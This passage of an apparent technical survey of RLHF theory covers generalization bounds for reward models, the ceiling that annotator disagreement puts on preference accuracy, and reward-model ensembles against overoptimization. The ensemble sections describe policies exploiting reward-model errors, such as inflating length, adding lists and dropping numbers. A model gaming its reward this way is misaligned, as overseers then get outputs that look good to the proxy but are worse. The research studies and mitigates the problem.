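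The KL-penalized objective allows the same shortcut. For a known reward between 0 and 1, one can draw $y$ from $\pi_0$, keep it with probability $e^{\eta(r(y)-1)}$, and otherwise draw again. The first response kept is an exact sample from the optimal penalized policy. This takes at most $e^\eta$ draws on average, which is 2.7 for $\eta=1$, 22,000 for $\eta=10$ and $5\times10^{21}$ for $\eta=50$. If 1% of the base model's responses have reward 1, the average is at most 100 draws for any $\eta$. When $\pi_0$ almost never produces a good response, training has to find one by generalizing from others. XPO's extra term does little to determine which one, because it lowers the probability of the reference responses and the network can move that probability to any of the alternatives.

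All of these methods also assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss. This is realistic for linear rewards with a logistic link, because the loss is convex. For neural networks, finding the best weights is NP-hard in the worst case, and in practice developers stop training after a fixed amount of data without knowing how far away the minimum is.

In the relaxed form of FREEHAND, if the policy's worst-case value falls short of the maximum by $\lambda\Delta$, the bound grows by $\lambda\Delta$. This at most doubles the bound as long as $\Delta$, measured in nats of log-likelihood, is below $2\log(\mathcal N_{[\,]}/\delta)$. For nine billion weights this allowance is about $2\times10^{11}$ nats, while a constant reward has a total log-loss of only 139,000 nats on 200,000 comparisons, so the condition is vacuous, as is the bound itself. If a sharper analysis reduced the logarithm to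 500, the allowance would be 1,000 nats, or 0.005 per comparison, and nobody has a way to check that a transformer's training comes that close.

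## Generalization bounds and measured preference accuracy

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, so their only source of error is the limited number of comparisons. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes only that the true reward is smooth, and bounds the loss from fitting a ReLU network to it by maximum likelihood.

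### Estimation and approximation

Write $\ell(r)$ for the expected log-likelihood of one comparison under reward $r$, and $\hat\ell(r)$ for its average over the $N$ comparisons in the data. If $\hat r$ is the network in the class $\mathcal F$ with the highest $\hat\ell$, then

$$\ell(r^*)-\ell(\hat r)\le 2\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}|\ell(r)-\hat\ell(r)|+\inf_{r\in\mathcal F}\big(\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\big).$$

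The first term is the estimation error, which grows with the size of the network. The second is the approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows and is zero under realizability.

The error shrinks at a rate that depends on the smoothness $\beta$ of the true reward and the number $d$ of input variables. For example, when $\beta=2$, the reward has bounded first and second derivatives. Up to logarithmic factors, a network whose depth is proportional to $M$ has an approximation error of order $M^{-2\beta/d}$ and an estimation error of order $M/\sqrt N$. The best choice of $M$ makes both errors of order $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$.

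The learner then picks the response with the highest estimated reward. An error in the estimate matters only if it changes this choice, which is less likely when the best response has a clear lead. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For any alternative response, the share of prompts on which the best response's winning probability exceeds one half by at most $t$ must be at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha$ near 0 this says almost nothing. With $\alpha=0.8$ the exponent is 4, so halving $t$ divides the permitted share by 16, and with $\alpha$ near 1 there are almost no close calls. The expected shortfall on a new prompt, which they call regret, is then of order

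$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}},$$

times a factor that depends on $d$, plus a smaller term for the confidence level.

For $d=4096$, $\beta=2$ and a million comparisons, this rate factor is 0.998 without a margin and 0.993 at the best margin. Halving the factor at the best margin would take $2^{2050}$ times as many comparisons. The exponent without a margin can be improved. A greedy choice loses at most the sum of the reward errors on two responses, so the shortfall is at most of the order of the square root of the mean squared error, whereas the theorem uses the cube root. Using the square root would lower the factor only from 0.998 to 0.997.

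The factor in front is a bigger problem. It contains $(\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1)^4\,d^{\lfloor\beta\rfloor+1}(\log N)^2$, which is about $10^{15}$ here, raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$. With the remaining constants set to 1, the bound is about $10^5$ without a margin and $10^{15}$ at the best margin. The margin condition makes the bound worse because it raises this large number to a higher power. Smoother rewards don't help either. With $\beta=4096$ the rate factor would be $N^{-1/3}$, but the power of $d$ alone would be about $10^{14{,}800}$. For $\beta=2$, the theorem also requires a network with 2.4 million layers, each 70 trillion units wide.

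Two assumptions fit language poorly. The first is that the data compares possible responses often enough to connect them all, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of possible responses. The second, the margin condition, fails when the responses include near-copies. Moving one comma in the best response barely changes its reward, so on every prompt the highest reward is only slightly above the second highest.

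Luo and colleagues trained networks on 16,384 comparisons, using lists of ten random numbers as prompts and two possible responses. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13. The shortfall first fell as the networks grew and then rose for the largest ones, with a broad range of sizes close to the best. This matches the trade-off between the two errors, but the bound is very loose. For $\beta=2$ and the best margin, the rate factor is 0.25 but the full bound is about two million, while no policy can lose more than 4. In a second experiment, the shortfall rose with the share of comparisons that were nearly random, meaning those with winning probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

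### If the inputs have fewer dimensions

A reward model's inputs may vary along far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the inputs near any one of them, and in some results for ordinary regression it replaces $d$ in the exponent. If the same held here, an intrinsic dimension of 20 would give a rate factor of 0.32 at the best margin and 0.68 without one. An intrinsic dimension of 5 would give 0.05 and 0.36.

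Luo and colleagues cite such regression results but state their theorem in terms of the full $d$, and their ten random inputs do have ten dimensions. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, say that feature vectors typically lie on a low-dimensional surface because prompts have limited variety. They test their theory on simulated features, so they don't give the dimension for a trained reward model either. Measuring it on the training responses alone wouldn't be enough, since the policy produces different responses as it trains.

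### Paying only for the trained model

The basic union bound gives every candidate in the class an equal share of the allowed failure probability $\delta$. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") divide $\delta$ unequally. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior $P$ over the candidates and gives candidate $h$ the share $P(h)\,\delta$. The guarantee for $h$ then contains $\log(1/P(h))$ in place of the log size of the class. If training produces a distribution $Q$ over candidates instead of a single one, this term becomes the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$.

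Compression bounds use a prior that favours candidates with short descriptions. A model that one can write down in $C$ bits gets a prior probability of about $2^{-C}$. If it is right on a share $\hat a$ of $N$ training comparisons, its expected accuracy on new ones is at least

$$\hat a-\sqrt{\frac{C\log2+2\log C+\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where the term $2\log C$ pays for marking the end of the description. For nine billion 16-bit weights and 200,000 comparisons, the square root is about 500, so the guarantee is vacuous. To bring it down to 0.1, the description must be shorter than about 5,700 bits, the size of 360 such weights.

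Descriptions that short can be enough for fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models trained on tasks where a program checks the answer, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. The pretrained model doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data, so only the change to its weights needs a description.

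Their method works because the bound depends on the final model but not on how they found it. They first train a teacher with reinforcement learning and a large adapter. A student model then learns to imitate the teacher on the student's own responses, but can change only 16 numbers in each of 249 parts of the network. These numbers are weights on fixed random matrices, which don't need to be stored because a shared seed regenerates them. Finally, they round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five levels.

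Sampling also makes a model's score depend on chance as well as on the task. To handle this, Zhu, Alur and Kang use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise to the model's logit for each token and picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's sampling probabilities exactly. The response is then a fixed function of the task, the noise and the model, and the noise has the same distribution for every candidate.

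The bound follows from the length of the description and the number of training tasks. The last column below applies their formula with 95% confidence, 64 responses per task and a random sample of 4,096 tasks for measuring training accuracy:

| Domain | Training tasks | Description in bits | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
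| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These gaps are consistent with the 6 to 11 points that Zhu, Alur and Kang report between the guarantee and the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points above that of the base model, so the bounds certify that the model learned something in training that carries over to new tasks. The compressed students keep 84–97% of their teachers' performance. Without the imitation step, the guarantee falls by 15% on average, and with an ordinary rank-1 adapter on the same model, the guarantee is vacuous.

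The formula applies to any score between 0 and 1, including preference accuracy, although none of these results concern preferences. If a reward model's adapter fits into 3,426 bits and the model gets 75% of 200,000 training comparisons right, its guaranteed accuracy on new comparisons would be 67%. Zhu, Alur and Kang don't test whether an adapter this small can learn people's preferences.

A developer who only wants to know the accuracy of a finished reward model can more easily measure it on held-out comparisons. With 4,096 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the model's true accuracy that is within two percentage points of the measured accuracy, regardless of network size. The compression bound is useful because it explains, without requiring held-out data, why a model trained on a finite sample can do well on new data.

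### A preference bound that stays above one half

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, state a PAC-Bayes bound for preferences themselves. Their variational reward model (VRM) doesn't compute a score directly from the text. From the prompt it infers a distribution over the importance of several objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness, and from the prompt and response it infers a distribution over features $z$. A small network turns samples from both into a reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem says, the expected share of comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most

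$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\log N+8}{2N-1}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the same share on the training data. $D$ adds up, over all $N$ comparisons, the KL divergences between the inferred distributions and their priors.

Since $D$ is a sum over the data, $D/(2N-1)$ doesn't shrink as $N$ grows unless the average divergence does. Liu, Xu and colleagues don't evaluate the bound in their experiments, and a short calculation shows that no value could be informative. The features of both responses have the same prior. If one drew them from it, the model would therefore rank the pair wrongly at least half the time, counting ties as errors. By Pinsker's inequality, moving to a distribution with KL divergence $k$ from the prior changes the probability of an error by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$. Averaged over the data, this gives

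$$\hat R\ \ge\ \tfrac12-\sqrt{\frac{D}{2N}}.$$

The theorem adds more than $\sqrt{D/(2N)}$ to $\hat R$, so its bound on the error always exceeds one half and can't guarantee that the model predicts preferences better than a coin flip. Liu, Xu and colleagues also claim that their bound is tighter than one for an ordinary reward model. They argue that training can't reduce the KL divergence in the ordinary model's bound, but they don't compute either bound.

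### Bounds for the whole pipeline

Even an accurate reward model is only an intermediate product, since the policy is what people use. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the value a developer measures for a policy and its true penalized value. The developer samples $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, scores them with the learned reward, and subtracts the KL penalty. To limit the effect of rare responses, many implementations clip the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

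$$\Big(1+\frac{2\tau}{\eta}\Big)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)+C_\pi\sqrt{L}+\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\big(|\log\tfrac{\pi}{\pi_0}|-\tau\big)_+\Big].$$

The first term is the sampling error. The second is the error from reward shift, where $L$ is the mean squared error of the reward model on the responses it trained on, and $C_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from them. The last term is the average amount that clipping cuts off.

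With 4,096 prompts, 64 responses each, $\eta=10$, $\tau=5$ and 95% confidence, the sampling error is 0.05. The error from reward shift can be much larger. It depends on $C_\pi^2$, the average over the old policy's responses of the squared ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Suppose that at every token the policy makes one half of the old probability mass 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely. Each token then multiplies $C_\pi^2$ by 1.01, so $C_\pi$ is about 12 for 500 tokens. A typical reward error of 0.05 on the training responses then permits an error of 0.6 in the policy's value.

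Tang and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ usually can't be observed from pairwise labels. It compares absolute scores, which pairwise labels don't determine, so even a reward model with perfect preference probabilities can have a large $L$. Their advice about clipping doesn't depend on $L$. A higher threshold increases the sampling error and reduces the bias. The best threshold under their bound clips a share of responses equal to twice the bracketed quantity in the first term, or about 5% in the example above.

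When the developer chooses the policy after seeing the evaluation data, a PAC-Bayes version of the bound adds the KL divergence between the final distribution over weights and a prior. Choosing among 20 checkpoints adds at most $\log 20\approx3$ nats. For weights that vary continuously, the divergence can grow with the number of weights. Ignoring the clipping factor, keeping the main sampling term below 0.1 with 100,000 prompts would limit nine billion weights to an average of $2\times10^{-7}$ nats each.

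Li, Yi and colleagues analyse policy training through algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one prompt in the data barely changes the result on any prompt, and stable methods perform about as well on new prompts as on the training data. For rewards that are linear in fixed features, they prove a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ prompts, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes the learner knows the true reward of every response, so it covers only training a policy from a given reward.

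They call the rate dimension-free, but its constant depends on the dimension through the reciprocal of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. If features of length at most 1 vary in $k$ directions, that eigenvalue is at most $1/k$, so its reciprocal is at least $k$. With $k=4096$, true weights of length at most 1 and a penalty weight of 1, their bound on the effect of replacing one prompt falls below 1 only after about 3.7 million prompts. To match the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, the analysis also requires $n^2$ steps of gradient ascent on the full data, or $n^4$ steps that each use one prompt. For 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ or $10^{16}$ steps.

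### What reward models score

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured it for an ordinary reward model and for VRM, both built on Qwen3-4B. The training data came from UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 annotations by GPT-4. RewardBench is a public test with several categories of comparisons, and the last row below is a cleaned part of UltraFeedback:

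| Test | Ordinary reward model | VRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| Difficult chat | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Safety | 76.7 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 89.0 | 92.4 |

(Their results table labels the last row a RewardBench total, but their text assigns the figures to UltraFeedback, and they aren't the averages of the other rows.)

Covering bounds based on the number of weights guarantee nothing at this scale, yet the ordinary model is right on about nine comparisons in ten. Its accuracy depends heavily on the test. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench. In most of the new test, models must pick the best of four responses. A model that ranks the best response above each of the others with probability 0.9, independently, picks it only 73% of the time. The change in format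 alone can therefore explain much of such a drop.

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At 1.1 points per doubling, a gain of ten points takes more than 500 times as much data. Accuracy rose with model size even though the parameter-counting bounds get worse as the model grows. Larger pretrained models evidently have better features, which those bounds don't take into account.

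### The ceiling from disagreement

People often disagree about which response is better, so even the true reward can't predict every choice. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy.

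The highest possible accuracy can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree. Let $p$ be the probability that a random annotator prefers the first response of a pair. Two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, while a perfect predictor matches one annotator with probability $\max(p,1-p)$. Suppose agreement is 75%. If every pair is equally hard, the highest possible accuracy is 85.4%, because $0.854^2+0.146^2=0.75$. If annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, it is 75%. Every other mixture of pairs with 75% agreement gives a value between these two.

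The same example shows that accuracy doesn't measure reward error. In the first case, the true reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model is $\log(0.854/0.146)\approx1.8$ for every pair. A reward model that puts every difference at 0.01 still orders every pair correctly, as does one that puts every difference at 100, so both have the highest possible accuracy, 85.4%. The likelihood would distinguish these models from the truth, but accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

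In the second case, a model can reverse its ranking of every disputed pair without changing its expected accuracy. If it also misranks some pairs on which everyone agrees, and these make up 1% of all pairs, its accuracy falls only from 75% to 74%, however bad the responses it prefers. A policy optimized for high scores may produce those responses.

GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, and labels from a single model can be more consistent than labels from a group of people. An accuracy of 92% on UltraFeedback measures agreement with GPT-4, so it doesn't contradict the ceiling for human annotators.

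### Accuracy and the trained policy

Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained policies, which allows a comparison between accuracy and the quality of the result. Six of their methods are DPO and its relatives, which only imply a reward. The other two use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a separate reward model. The table gives each method's accuracy on UltraFeedback and its win rate on Arena-Hard against an older GPT-4 model, for two starting policies:

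| Method | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B policy | Qwen3-8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | 54.7 | 62.0 | 56.2 |
| SimPO | 59.2 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| IPO | 60.7 | 54.6 | 65.5 |
| KTO | 70.7 | 43.9 | 69.5 |
| DPO | 75.7 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| Selective DPO | 82.3 | 51.7 | 60.4 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 89.0 | 55.3 | 60.4 |
| PPO, VRM | 92.4 | 65.5 | 84.0 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best policy in both cases, but the ranking of the other policies did not consistently follow accuracy. WPO, which has the lowest accuracy in the table, produced the second-best policy from Qwen2.5-7B and the worst from Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, DPO beat PPO with the ordinary reward model by ten points, although DPO's implied reward was 13 points less accurate. This is weak evidence about what caused the differences between policies, because the methods differ in more than their rewards and the reward models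 start from a smaller network than either policy. Even between the two PPO rows, where the reward model is the main difference, the result depends on the benchmark. VRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.8% to 50.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 55.3% to 52.0% for Qwen3-8B.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the current policy is likely to produce, no matter how accurately it ranks them. A less accurate reward model whose scores are more spread out can therefore lead to a better policy in the same training time. This spread depends on which responses the current policy is likely to produce, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

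The scale of the learned reward has a related effect on the KL-penalized optimum. Take three responses with true rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, a reference policy that chooses each equally often, and $\eta=10$. A reward model that scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0 orders every pair correctly, but its optimal policy is still almost uniform and earns an average true reward of 0.67. Another model scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, which misorders one of the three pairs. Its optimal policy almost never picks the response with true reward 0 and earns an average of 0.93.

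Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix this example, and the policy would earn 0.999. But rescaling can't fix a model that separates the responses in a test set but gives nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this problem unless the test responses come from that policy.

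## Reward-model ensembles as a source of pessimism

Training moves a policy towards the responses the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates. The learned reward and the true reward usually rise together at first, but later the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A common defence is to train several reward models and act on a cautious summary of their scores. This is a rough substitute for pessimism over a likelihood confidence set.

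### The rise and fall of the true reward

Tracing this curve requires knowing the true reward at many points, which would take many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judge with a reward model with six billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score.

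Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-$n$, that divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\rm bon}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\rm RL}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\tfrac14$, for example, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to about 147 samples, and drawing more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it held up in a later test up to 60,000. The same formula as for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses GPT-4's judgements as the true reward.

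More comparisons and larger proxies both gave higher gold rewards, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise. Selecting responses for a high learned reward then raises the true reward by half as much on average. For the true reward to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or get worse as the policy moves away from the training data.

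### Combining several scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of $K$ reward models: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus $\lambda$ times their variance. Suppose three models give an honest response scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and give a response that exploits an error in the first model scores of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4. The exploit has the higher mean, 0.9 against 0.8, but the honest response has the higher minimum, 0.7 against 0.3, and the higher variance-penalized mean with $\lambda=0.5$, 0.80 against 0.60.

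Taking the minimum works only if the models' scores share a common level. Comparisons don't determine that level, so one model might score every response to a prompt five units lower than the others, and the minimum would then always be that model's score. FREEHAND avoids the problem by subtracting a reference reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead add a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

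Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An adversary may shift weight towards the lowest scores, but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r=-\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e^{-\eta r_k}\Big).$$

The ensemble score $\tilde r$ approaches the mean of the models' scores as $\eta$ goes to zero and their minimum as $\eta$ grows. If four models score a response 1 and the fifth scores it $-1$, the mean is 0.6, while $\tilde r$ is 0.18 for $\eta=1$ and $-0.84$ for $\eta=10$. For normally distributed scores, the formula becomes the mean minus $\eta/2$ times the variance. Applied to the example, this simpler formula gives 0.2 for $\eta=1$ but $-3.4$ for $\eta=10$, far below any of the five scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues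 put the estimate's relative error at about 71% for five models, even if the scores are normal.

### Five members and 4,096 directions

The amount of protection an ensemble gives is easiest to see when the reward is linear in 4,096 frozen features. Suppose that, given the data, the weights follow a normal distribution. In the best case for the ensemble, the weights of every member and of the true reward are independent draws from this distribution. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a response's reward minus that of a reference response.

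The lowest of five draws lies on average $1.16\sigma$ below the mean, and the lowest of 100 about $2.5\sigma$. The theoretical confidence set is much wider. If the distribution is rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction, the squared distance of the true weights from the centre averages 4,096, so an ellipsoid that contains them with 95% probability needs a radius of about 65, slightly more than $\sqrt{4096}=64$. For every response, the lowest lead in this ellipsoid is $65\sigma$ below the mean. An ensemble would need roughly $10^{920}$ members for its minimum to fall that low on average.

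For a response fixed in advance, $65\sigma$ is far too cautious. The true reward is equally likely to take any rank among the draws, so it lies below all five members with probability $1/6$ and below all 100 with probability $1/101$.

However, optimization searches for responses that the members overrate. In the rescaled units, the five members' errors are nearly orthogonal vectors of length about 64. If a response's features point along the sum of these vectors, every member scores it about $64/\sqrt5\approx29$ standard deviations too high. Their scores agree, so the minimum is no lower than the mean. The largest possible error would be $64\sigma$ with a single model and $6.4\sigma$ with 100 members. In this worst case, all of the improvement comes from averaging rather than from taking the minimum. The ellipsoid still gives a valid lower limit because it covers all directions at once. The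 features of real responses can't point in every direction, and staying close to the reference policy narrows the search further, so actual errors should be smaller.

FREEHAND's theorem doesn't apply to ensembles, because its proof requires the true reward to be in the set the learner minimizes over. Five trained networks almost certainly don't include it, so their minimum can be higher than the true reward. The ensemble also takes a separate minimum for each response, whereas FREEHAND takes a single minimum of the policy's average reward. If one member gives a policy leads of 1 and 0 on two prompts and another gives 0 and 1, the policy's average lead is 0.5 under both members, but the average of the separate minima is 0. An ensemble can therefore be too cautious about one policy and not cautious enough about another.

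Trained ensemble members aren't draws from the right distribution either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses ensembles trained once on a fixed dataset. In a linear model with more weights than data points, gradient descent doesn't change the weights in directions orthogonal to every input, so each member keeps its random initial values in those directions. Doubling the scale of those values quadruples the variance between members trained on the same data. If the loss instead has a single minimum, as with a quadratic penalty on the weights of a linear model, the spread between fully trained members is zero, however few data there are.

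### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. To imitate disagreement among people, they repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seeds changed only the initial output layer and the order of the examples.

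For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than that of a single model, and 70–75% higher when flipped labels added noise. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did with noisy labels. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with weight 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, evidently because the policy exploited errors that the members didn't share. With the variance penalty, the variance grew only about 20%.

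Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors that ensemble members share. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task on human preferences. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same held-out accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they also overrated the responses that the others scored highest.

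An ensemble whose members come from different pretraining runs should therefore be more robust. With best-of-$n$ on the summaries, policies beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five. These win rates were computed using a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may share some of the errors. Ensembles also did better when the evaluation used PaLM 2, a separate language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences, but this evaluation showed more overoptimization under PPO. The choice of rule for combining the members' rewards mattered little, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

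Even with five pretraining runs, the ensemble kept the errors that all its members made. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data contained lists, but after PPO about half of the policy's responses did. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers.

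### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take up five times the memory of one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shares most of the network between members. In one version, each member has its own linear output layer on a shared transformer. In another, each member also has its own low-rank adapter. With the rank-8 adapters from the earlier example, five members would add about 21 million weights to a nine-billion-weight model, whereas four more full models would add 36 billion.

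Zhang and colleagues trained ensembles of three reward models based on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn questions, the average scores were 4.16 for separate models, 4.20 for shared models with separate output layers, and 4.35 for adapters, each with an error of 0.10 to 0.14. The adapters did at least as well, but the comparison is confounded because the adapter version first trained the shared network on one dataset and then the adapters on another. Zhang and colleagues describe the tested policies as trained with PPO but also say they couldn't run PPO with separate models, so the 4.16 score is puzzling. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean gave about the same results as using the mean alone.

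*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shares even more of the model among ensemble members by freezing the two-billion-parameter Gemma model and training only the output layers, which have 20,480 weights in total. The members disagreed on RewardBench comparisons, which the paper takes as evidence of meaningful variation in the learned preferences. But with linear output layers and many noisy comparisons, the preference loss normally has a single minimum, so if identically trained members still differ, part of the reason may be that training stopped before they reached it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even adapters require too much memory and computation, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one trained reward model.

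### Ensembles against Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian output layer gives one such estimate. For frozen features $z$, it sets the uncertainty of a reward to $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where $H$ is the sum of the outer products of the feature differences in the training comparisons. The formula for the width of the ellipsoid is the same except for a multiplier.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of adapters, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to get several scores. The reward models started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout) or from Skywork models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Training used three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and testing used RewardBench. Each method gives every response an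 interval, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The main metric rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but ensembles of output networks beat it when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with frozen features gained most from the Skywork models, while adapters and dropout did better with the plain language models. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

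For two Qwen3 models, the intervals were also well calibrated on average. However, *RewardUQ* doesn't train policies, so it didn't test the intervals on responses selected because the reward models overrate them. Calibration on a fixed test set can support a multiplier of about 2, which is enough for a 95% interval at one response, but we can't tell from it whether 2 is enough when a policy chooses the response. The theorem uses 65 for that case.

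### Errors that disagreement misses

Errors that every member makes don't show up as disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each member's error as a shared part plus an individual part. Averaging reduces only the individual part, and differences between members depend only on that part. The scores alone can't reveal the shared part. If all members overrate a response by 1, their scores are the same as if the response were better by 1 and rated correctly. Only an outside measure of quality, such as a human judgement or an automatic check, can distinguish these cases.

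In one audit, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If all errors have the same variance and every pair of models has the same correlation, that correlation is 0.56, and an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. For the best of 32 responses, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the average overestimate is 2.6 standard deviations of a single model's error with one model, 2.15 with four such models, and 1.96 with unlimited ones. Four independent models would lower it to 1.3. The correlation may be somewhat overstated, because the audit measured quality with another learned model, whose noise looks like an error shared by all the models in the ensemble.

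In a second audit with exact answers, five reward models scored 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for the highest minimum score and 7.5% for the best single model. No combination rule was reliably better than the mean. The attempts came from a very small language model, and only 3% were correct, so the result may not hold for stronger language models.

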